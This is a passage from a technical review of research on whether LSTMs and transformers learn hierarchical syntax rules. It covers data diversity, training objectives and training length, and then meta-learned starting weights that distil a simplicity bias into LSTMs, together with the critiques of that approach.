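| 50 or more | Stable training and the hierarchical rule |

Networks trained on sentences with only one tree structure applied the hierarchical rule to sentences with similar structures and answered at random on the others. They had memorised a sentence pattern, much as Saphra and Lopez's LSTM came to rely on familiar scaffolds. Diversity did not in itself favour the hierarchical rule. When 99% of the copying examples were right-branching, greater diversity among the remaining 1% led networks to apply the linear rule consistently.

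Ahuja and colleagues offer a related explanation, which is that diverse data can make a hierarchical grammar the simplest adequate description. They scored a grammar $G$ on data $D$ by

$$p(G \mid D) \propto p(D \mid G) \, p(G)$$

where $p(G)$ is higher for grammars with fewer symbols and rules, and $p(D \mid G)$ is higher for grammars that fit the data more closely. They compared a hierarchical grammar, a linear one in which verbs agree with the latest noun, and a minimal one that lets any type of word follow any other. The logarithms of the two factors add up to a total, and the highest total wins:

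| Data | Grammar | Simplicity | Fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 sentence types | Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1,006 |
| | Linear | −619 | −616 | −1,235 |
| | Minimal | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 |
| 12 sentence types | Hierarchical | −169 | −34 | −203 |
| | Linear | −190 | −30 | −220 |
| | Minimal | −51 | −121 | −172 |

The linear grammar fits slightly better in both cases, but it needs 63 rules for the diverse data, while the hierarchical grammar needs 38. Transformers trained on the 120 types almost always chose the hierarchically correct verb, and those trained on the 12 types did so about half the time. This matches the scores, since the minimal grammar contains no agreement rule.

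However, only the larger set in this comparison contained relative clauses, so centre embedding rather than diversity could have caused the difference. Qin and colleagues' experiments are better evidence that diversity also matters, because they varied diversity among centre-embedded sentences alone.

### The objective and the length of training

Qin and colleagues trained all their transformers for 300,000 steps because earlier work had shown that the hierarchical rule can appear very late. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) kept training transformers on McCoy and colleagues' tasks long after accuracy on ordinary examples had stopped improving. When earlier studies would have stopped training, average accuracy on the generalisation set was below 40% for questions and below 50% for tense. With further training, it reached about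 80%, and several runs were nearly perfect. Networks of intermediate depth succeeded most often, while those with very few or very many layers usually failed.

Murty and colleagues attributed the failure of transformers in earlier studies to short training and unsuitable depth. Ahuja and colleagues showed that the objective matters as well. In the example "my walrus does move the dogs that do wait", the statement, the task marker and the question together contain 21 symbols, counting punctuation. A language model's training error includes all of them:

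$$-\sum_{i=1}^{21} \log p(s_i \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1})$$

McCoy and colleagues used the sequence-to-sequence objective, in which the sum starts at $i = 12$, the first word of the question. Transformers trained this way did not learn the hierarchical rule for questions even after 300,000 steps.

Those transformers had a separate encoder and decoder, so they differed from the language model in design as well as objective. Ahuja and colleagues therefore also trained a model with the language model's design, counting only errors on the question's words. On English questions, its average accuracy was at most 60% in any configuration they tried, compared with 76% for ordinary language modelling. Predicting the input helps but is not always necessary, since some configurations without it did as well as language modelling on German questions and passive sentences.

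The closest recurrent counterparts are Ahuja and colleagues' GRUs, which learned the hierarchical rule for questions only when trained as language models. Their training also lasted 300,000 steps, or 24 passes through the question data, under both objectives, so long training was not enough for them either. Ahuja and colleagues did not train LSTMs or test the GRUs on tense.

### Why the same sentences did not help the LSTMs

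McCoy and colleagues' LSTMs had centre-embedded sentences to copy and still followed the linear rule. The same data gave different results in other studies:

| Study | Network | Words in the training error | Length of training | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCoy and colleagues | LSTM | Output only | Until validation accuracy stalled | Linear |
| Ahuja and colleagues | GRU | Output only | 24 passes | Not hierarchical |
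| Ahuja and colleagues | GRU | Input and output | 24 passes | Hierarchical |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Transformer | Output only | 24 passes | Not hierarchical |
| Murty and colleagues | Transformer | Input and output | Until validation accuracy stalled | Mostly not hierarchical |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Transformer | Input and output | 24 passes | Mostly hierarchical |

The LSTMs may have had far less training than the other models. McCoy and colleagues used batches of five examples and could stop training after 30,000 batches, or one and a half passes through the 100,000 examples. But the GRUs and transformers that predicted only the output also failed after 24 passes, so longer training would probably not have been enough for the LSTMs.

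The training objective could also determine whether centre-embedded sentences help. When a network copies "The newts that my yak does see do fly", it has already read the word "do" and only needs to recall it. It needs to work out that "do" agrees with "newts" only if it must predict each word as it reads the sentence. The copying examples may therefore have made centre-embedded sentences familiar to McCoy and colleagues' LSTMs while doing little to teach them the structure. Qin and colleagues' transformers had to predict every word, so the same sentences could have taught them more. This explanation is untested, because Qin and colleagues used only the language-modelling objective.

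Architecture probably also plays some part. With the same data, objective and stopping rule, one of McCoy and colleagues' GRUs preferred the hierarchical rule and the LSTMs did not. Training an LSTM to predict every word does not guarantee that it will prefer the hierarchical rule. Yedetore and colleagues' LSTMs predicted both the statement and the question, but still favoured the linear rule after training on real questions. DuSell and Cotterell's LSTM language models never learned the task, so their results cannot settle the matter.

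None of these studies varied architecture, objective and length of training separately. An experiment that did so could train LSTMs with attention, which can copy the sentences, under both objectives and for short and long periods. Repeating each condition over many seeds without the centre-embedded copying examples would show whether an LSTM can use those examples when it has to predict them.

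## The same LSTM with different starting weights

Nearly all the LSTMs described so far started training from small random weights. Changing these random weights made no clear difference in Liška and colleagues' composition experiments, but starting weights chosen for a purpose can make a large one. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 experiment in which a network with starting weights set by meta-learning learned new linguistic rules from 100 examples, while the same architecture with ordinary starting weights needed roughly 20,000.

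In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) used meta-learning to give an LSTM a bias toward languages with short descriptions.

### A program that prefers simple languages

The preference came from a Bayesian learner that Yang and Piantadosi published in 2022. Their program searches for the rule behind a set of strings, balancing each rule's fit against the length of its description. From a, aa and aaa, it infers that the language allows any number of a's. A list of the three strings would fit the data equally well, but it takes longer to describe.

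McCoy and Griffiths built artificial languages from a few similar components:

| Component | Example | Some of the strings |
|---|---|---|
| Joining and choice | A, then one or more C's, then F or B | ACF, ACB, ACCF |
| Repetition at the edge | AB after AB | AB, ABAB, ABABAB |
| Repetition in the middle | AB inside AB | AB, AABB, AAABBB |
| Synchrony | Two parts that correspond symbol by symbol | ACCB, AABACCBBDB |

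Repetition at the edge resembles phrases like "under the vase on the table in the library", and repetition in the middle resembles centre embedding. In the synchrony example, each A before CC corresponds to a B after it, and each B before CC corresponds to a D after it. A random procedure combines these components into languages, and languages that need fewer components come up more often. The LSTM was meant to acquire this bias towards languages with fewer components.

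These components differ from Yang and Piantadosi's. When McCoy and Griffiths drew 10,000 languages from the original program, 94.4% contained only one string, so an LSTM would have needed an unrealistically large sample to learn much from them.

### The meta-learning loop

The form of meta-learning they used is called model-agnostic meta-learning. McCoy and Griffiths sampled 25,000 languages and repeated these steps for each one:

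1. Copy the LSTM's current starting weights $M$ into a temporary network $M'$.
2. Train the copy to predict the next symbol, using between 10 and 200 strings of the language.
3. Measure the copy's prediction error on 1,000 newly drawn strings of the same language.
4. Adjust $M$ so that a new copy would have a lower error after the same training.
5. Discard $M'$ and move on to the next language.

Step 2 uses the inner update, which is ordinary gradient descent. After each batch of ten strings, the copy changes by

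$$M' \leftarrow M' - \alpha \nabla_{M'} L_{\text{train}}(M')$$

where $L_{\text{train}}$ is the error on the batch and the learning rate α is 1. Step 4 is the outer update:

$$M_{i+1} = M_i - \gamma \nabla_{M_i} L_{\text{test}}(M'_i)$$

Here γ is a second learning rate and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the error from step 3. The error is measured on the trained copy, but the gradient is taken with respect to the weights before training, so it must be backpropagated through all the inner updates. Among other refinements to this basic version, McCoy and Griffiths measured the test error after every batch and added up the results, which favours starting weights that lead to fast learning.

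A network with one weight $w$ shows the effect. Suppose its error on a language is half the squared distance between $w$ and that language's ideal weight, which is 2 for one language and 4 for another. With α = 0.5, an inner update moves $w$ halfway to the ideal. One update from 0 moves $w$ to 1 for the first language and 2 for the second. One update from 3 moves it to 2.5 and 3.5, each only half a unit from the ideal.

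The outer update moves the starting weight gradually toward a better value. For the first language, the copy that started from 0 has an error of 0.5 after its update, and the gradient of that error with respect to the starting weight is −0.5. With γ = 0.2, the starting weight moves from 0 to 0.1. After many rounds with both languages, the starting weight settles near 3, which is close to the correct weight for each language but not equal to either.

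Training an LSTM on all 25,000 languages as one large dataset worked substantially worse than meta-learning. McCoy and Griffiths use meta-learning only to build a bias into a network, and they don't claim that humans acquire their biases this way.

### Fifty-six formal languages

McCoy and Griffiths tested the LSTM on the 56 formal languages that Yang and Piantadosi had used, none of which had appeared in meta-training. For each language, they trained the network on 1 to 10,000 strings and computed an F-score. The score combines the share of the network's 25 most probable strings that belong to the language with the share of the language's 25 most probable strings that the network produces.

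By this measure, the meta-trained LSTM needed about as little data as the Bayesian learner. An LSTM with the same architecture but random starting weights needed about ten times as much. Once meta-training was over, the meta-trained LSTM took at most five minutes to learn a language, while the Bayesian learner took between one minute and seven days.

To check that the LSTM had acquired the intended bias, McCoy and Griffiths ran the meta-training again, once leaving out repetition and once leaving out synchrony. On eight test languages that require repetition but not synchrony, the networks meta-trained without repetition did much worse than the others. On eight that require both, leaving out either component hurt performance. The content of the meta-training thus affected which languages the LSTM could learn quickly.

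McCoy and Griffiths also tried this procedure with transformers and found it less effective, probably because LSTMs are better at some of the operations these languages require.

### English

Yang and Piantadosi's program is too slow to learn from millions of words, but an LSTM can, whatever its starting weights. McCoy and Griffiths trained their LSTM on the 8.6 million words of speech to children that Yedetore and colleagues had used. Because the artificial languages had at most ten symbols and the English text has a vocabulary of 17,096, they replaced the LSTM's input and output layers with new ones that had random weights, and kept the meta-learned weights in between.

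Over 40 runs, perplexity averaged 19.66 with meta-learned starting weights and 19.75 with random ones, a statistically significant but tiny difference. A bias has less effect when the training set is large, so McCoy and Griffiths also tried smaller sets. In a preprint of the same title (McCoy and Griffiths, 2023), the largest improvement was for LSTMs with 64 hidden units trained on one thirty-second of the text, where the meta-learned weights lowered perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2. With 1,024 units and half of the text, they lowered it from 23.4 to 22.7.

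They also compared pairs of sentences such as "Who will the judge and the spy visit?" and the ungrammatical "Who will the judge visit the spy and?". On four collections of such pairs, meta-learning raised accuracy by at most about 1.4 percentage points. In two of the collections, much of the gain came from pairs that test repeated phrases:

| | |
|---|---|
| Grammatical | The book on the chair in the room **is blue**. |
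| Ungrammatical | The book was on the chair in the room **is blue**. |

The network is right if it gives "is blue" a higher probability in the first sentence. The meta-trained LSTM was usually better at this when the sentence contained several prepositional phrases. That fits its exposure to repetition, although leaving synchrony out of meta-training also reduced performance here. Passing the test is weak evidence of hierarchical structure, because a network could do so by tracking whether the main verb has already appeared, without representing how the phrases fit together.

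Bowers (2025), in *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, denies that the simulations show rapid learning of English, and the perplexities support this objection. For the LSTM with 1,024 units and random starting weights, doubling the text from half the corpus to all of it lowered perplexity by about 3.7. With half the corpus, meta-learning lowered perplexity by 0.7, about a fifth as much as doubling the text did, whereas on the formal languages it helped as much as a tenfold increase in data.

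### A starting point or a prior

Tarshish and colleagues (2026) raise a more fundamental objection to the word "prior" in the paper's title. In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, they argue that meta-learning supplies a good starting point, not a prior. A Bayesian learner weighs a hypothesis's fit to the data against its prior probability, as Ahuja and colleagues did when they compared grammars. The prior penalises complicated hypotheses throughout the search. But once McCoy and Griffiths' LSTM starts learning a particular language, its objective measures only fit, so nothing in the objective keeps it near simple solutions.

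One could reply that stopping early has a similar effect to a prior, because a network can reach only nearby solutions in a few updates. In 2018, Grant and colleagues argued mathematically that this kind of meta-learning can be interpreted as estimating a prior. Well and colleagues answer that the proof covers only linear regression under specific assumptions. Even if the proof extended to LSTMs, the resulting prior might not match the intended one.

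Well and colleagues also tested what happens without early stopping, by extending training to 55 passes through the data. McCoy and Griffiths had used six passes for 10 strings and 15 passes for 100. As the error on the training strings fell, the error on a million test strings rose, most clearly in languages with many possible strings. One such language contains every string that begins with a and ends with b. Its test set had 13,717 different strings, and only six of them were among the ten training strings. The test error stayed low in restrictive languages, where memorising the training strings was often enough.

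A learner with an effective prior should not get worse with more training, so the result supports Well and colleagues' objection. It does not establish their further conclusion that the LSTM retains no meaningful prior from meta-training. Ordinary LSTMs also overfit when they train on ten strings for a long time, and the meta-trained one might still overfit less.

Part of the dispute is about terminology. Starting weights that lead a network to one generalisation instead of another are an inductive bias, whether or not they are a Bayesian prior. But if the preference fades during training, the bias is weaker than the comparison with a Bayesian learner suggests.

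### Counting past the 25 most frequent strings

The third objection is that the F-score says little about whether a network has learned a rule. Well and colleagues illustrate this with the counting language $a^n b^n$. In their data, short strings are much more common than long ones:

$$p(n) = \frac{1}{3} \left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^{n-1}$$

The 25 most frequent strings are therefore those with $n$ from 1 to 25. The longest string in a training set of 1,000 had $n = 16$, so many of the strings used to score a network were in its training data.

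Well and colleagues checked whether the meta-trained LSTM predicted the end of the string after exactly the right number of b's, for every $n$ up to 1,000:

| Training strings | Largest $n$ in training | F-score | Largest $n$ with the end in the right place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.68 | 51 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.84 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 1 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 1 | 42 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 1 | 45 |

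With 1,000 training strings, the LSTM had a perfect F-score but failed from $n = 39$ onwards. It predicted the end too early, and the error grew with $n$. Yang and Piantadosi's program found the actual rule from the same number of strings, so it would be right for any $n$.

The perfect score was not entirely due to memorisation, since it covers strings with $n$ from 17 to 25. But only about one string in five million has $n$ above 38, so neither the F-score nor the training data could reveal the failure.

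The first row of the table shows that after training on ten strings with at most four a's, the LSTM put the end of the string in the right place up to $n = 51$. It can hardly have learned this from the ten strings, so much of its ability to count must have come from its starting weights. More training data raised the F-score but did not let the LSTM count any higher. On $a^n b^n c^n$, more data did raise the limit, from 21 with ten strings to 82 with 100,000.

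McCoy and Griffiths gave Well and colleagues feedback on a draft but do not appear to have published a reply. Their experiments with missing components come closest to answering it. These experiments show that the content of meta-training matters, but not that its effect persists through longer training or extends to longer strings.

### The standard training loss

Well and colleagues trace these failures partly to the objective. The standard loss, cross-entropy, measures only how well a network predicts the training data. They draw on *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, which compares trained LSTMs with a hand-built one that has three hidden units and handles $a^n b^n$ correctly for any $n$. The best trained network, found in a search over 3,360 configurations, was the one that failed from $n = 73$.

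A network that has learned the rule perfectly may not have the lowest cross-entropy loss. The training strings are a random sample, so the frequencies of different lengths differ slightly from the true probabilities. A network that fits these chance differences can have a lower loss than the perfect network, and one of the trained LSTMs did.

A common remedy is to penalize the size of the weights, measured as either the sum of their absolute values (L1) or the sum of their squares (L2). This makes the problem worse here, because exact counting requires gates that are fully open or fully closed, which the hand-built LSTM achieves with weights of 127.

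The alternative is minimum description length, which adds the number of bits needed to write down the network $H$ to the number needed to encode the data $D$ with its help:

$$|H| + |D:H|$$

Each weight is written as a fraction. A weight of 127 takes fewer than 20 bits, while 0.387, or 387/1000, takes 41. Under an L2 penalty, the first would cost 16,129 and the second about 0.15. The lowest losses that the researchers found in the neighbourhood of each network were:

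| Objective | Near the hand-built LSTM | Near the best trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| Cross-entropy with L1 penalty | 250 | 16.7 |
| Cross-entropy with L2 penalty | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| Minimum description length | 3,920 | 5,880 |

The penalties in the table have the smallest strength tested, 0.1. Only minimum description length favours the network that counts correctly. But the researchers searched only part of the space of possible weights, so a different network could do better on any of these objectives.

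Gradient descent cannot minimise this description length directly, because a tiny change in a weight can make its fraction much longer or shorter. Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, used an evolutionary search instead. They found small networks for $a^n b^n$, $a^n b^n c^n$ and several other languages, and proved that many of them are correct for strings of any length. The search also changed how the units were connected, so these networks differed from an ordinary LSTM in more than their objective. Still, the hand-built network shows that an LSTM's design allows it to count indefinitely, though its training objective does little to favour weights that do so.

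### Counters or a preference for simplicity

Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, propose that meta-trained starting weights help because they contain mechanisms, such as counters, that the network can reuse in new languages, rather than a prior.

They tested this with LSTMs of the same size as McCoy and Griffiths'. They created 5,000 formal languages of varying complexity, then meta-trained some networks mostly on the simple ones and others mostly on the complex ones. If meta-training instilled the preference in its data, the networks trained mostly on complex languages should have learned new languages less well. Both groups did about equally well, and much better than LSTMs without meta-training.

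They then meta-trained each network on a single language, changing which symbols stood for which letters each round. Meta-training on a language such as $a^n b^n c^n$ could help an LSTM learn different languages as much as meta-training on the 5,000 did, even though a prior learned from one language should put all its probability on that language and be useless for others. Languages that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise, such as strings of any number of a's, gave little or no benefit. GRUs, which cannot count without bound, gained nothing from the same meta-training.

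These results are strong evidence against the idea that the LSTM must be exposed to a preference for simplicity to benefit. The evidence for counters is less direct. Goodale and colleagues acknowledge that they did not look for counters inside the networks, and a GRU differs from an LSTM in other ways. McCoy and Griffiths' experiments with missing components cannot distinguish between the two accounts, because removing repetition from the languages also removes the need for any mechanism that handles it.

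A network that only counts can handle nested strings like AABB, but not hierarchical structure with several kinds of nested phrase. Goodale and colleagues' LSTMs succeeded on $a^n b^n c^n$ but never fully learned to copy a string, which requires remembering each symbol and its position. Meta-training may therefore have given the LSTMs a better way to count without making them more likely to represent phrases.

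### How far starting weights can replace architecture

Bencomo and colleagues gave different architectures the same kind of meta-training. They trained 430 models, including LSTMs, transformers, convolutional networks and simple feedforward networks, on tasks that didn't involve language. In one task, the network had to infer a rule such as "red and square" from a few labelled objects. With ten examples and random starting weights, average accuracy ranged from 78% to 86%, depending on the architecture and on how the objects were presented. With meta-learned weights, it ranged from 94% to 95%, after one update instead of 200.

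Architecture mattered more when the task was to recognise handwritten characters from five examples of each. Meta-learning raised the transformer's accuracy from 12% to 90%, but the LSTM's only from 8% to 26%. Starting weights can therefore make up for some, but not all, differences in architecture.

Meta-trained starting weights can also do harm. In a third task, the network had to infer a function that gives the remainder after division by some number. Bencomo and colleagues meta-trained networks on divisors from 1 to 20 and tested them on 21 to 40. The meta-trained LSTMs' average squared error was below 0.1 on the divisors used in meta-training and between 88 and 113 on the new ones. LSTMs with random starting weights had errors between 22 and 58 on the new divisors after ten updates. The meta-trained LSTM kept producing curves like those from its meta-training, even when they clearly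 didn't fit the examples. English is also very different from the artificial languages in McCoy and Griffiths' meta-training, which may be one reason why the benefit was so small on English.

Despite these limits, the formal-language results show that the amount of data an LSTM needs can change by a factor of ten with no change to its architecture. A standard LSTM's failure to find a rule is therefore evidence about the combination of its architecture, random starting weights and training objective. The same is true of the LSTMs that followed the linear rule for questions. Other starting weights might lead them to the hierarchical rule, but weights that only improve counting probably would not, and might even favour rules about word order. A direct test would be to meta-train an LSTM on languages whose rules refer to phrases, then give it the ambiguous questions.

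If that succeeded, the LSTM would have the preference before it read its first question, as it would with an innate bias. But the preference would still have come from data, namely the languages the researchers chose for meta-training.
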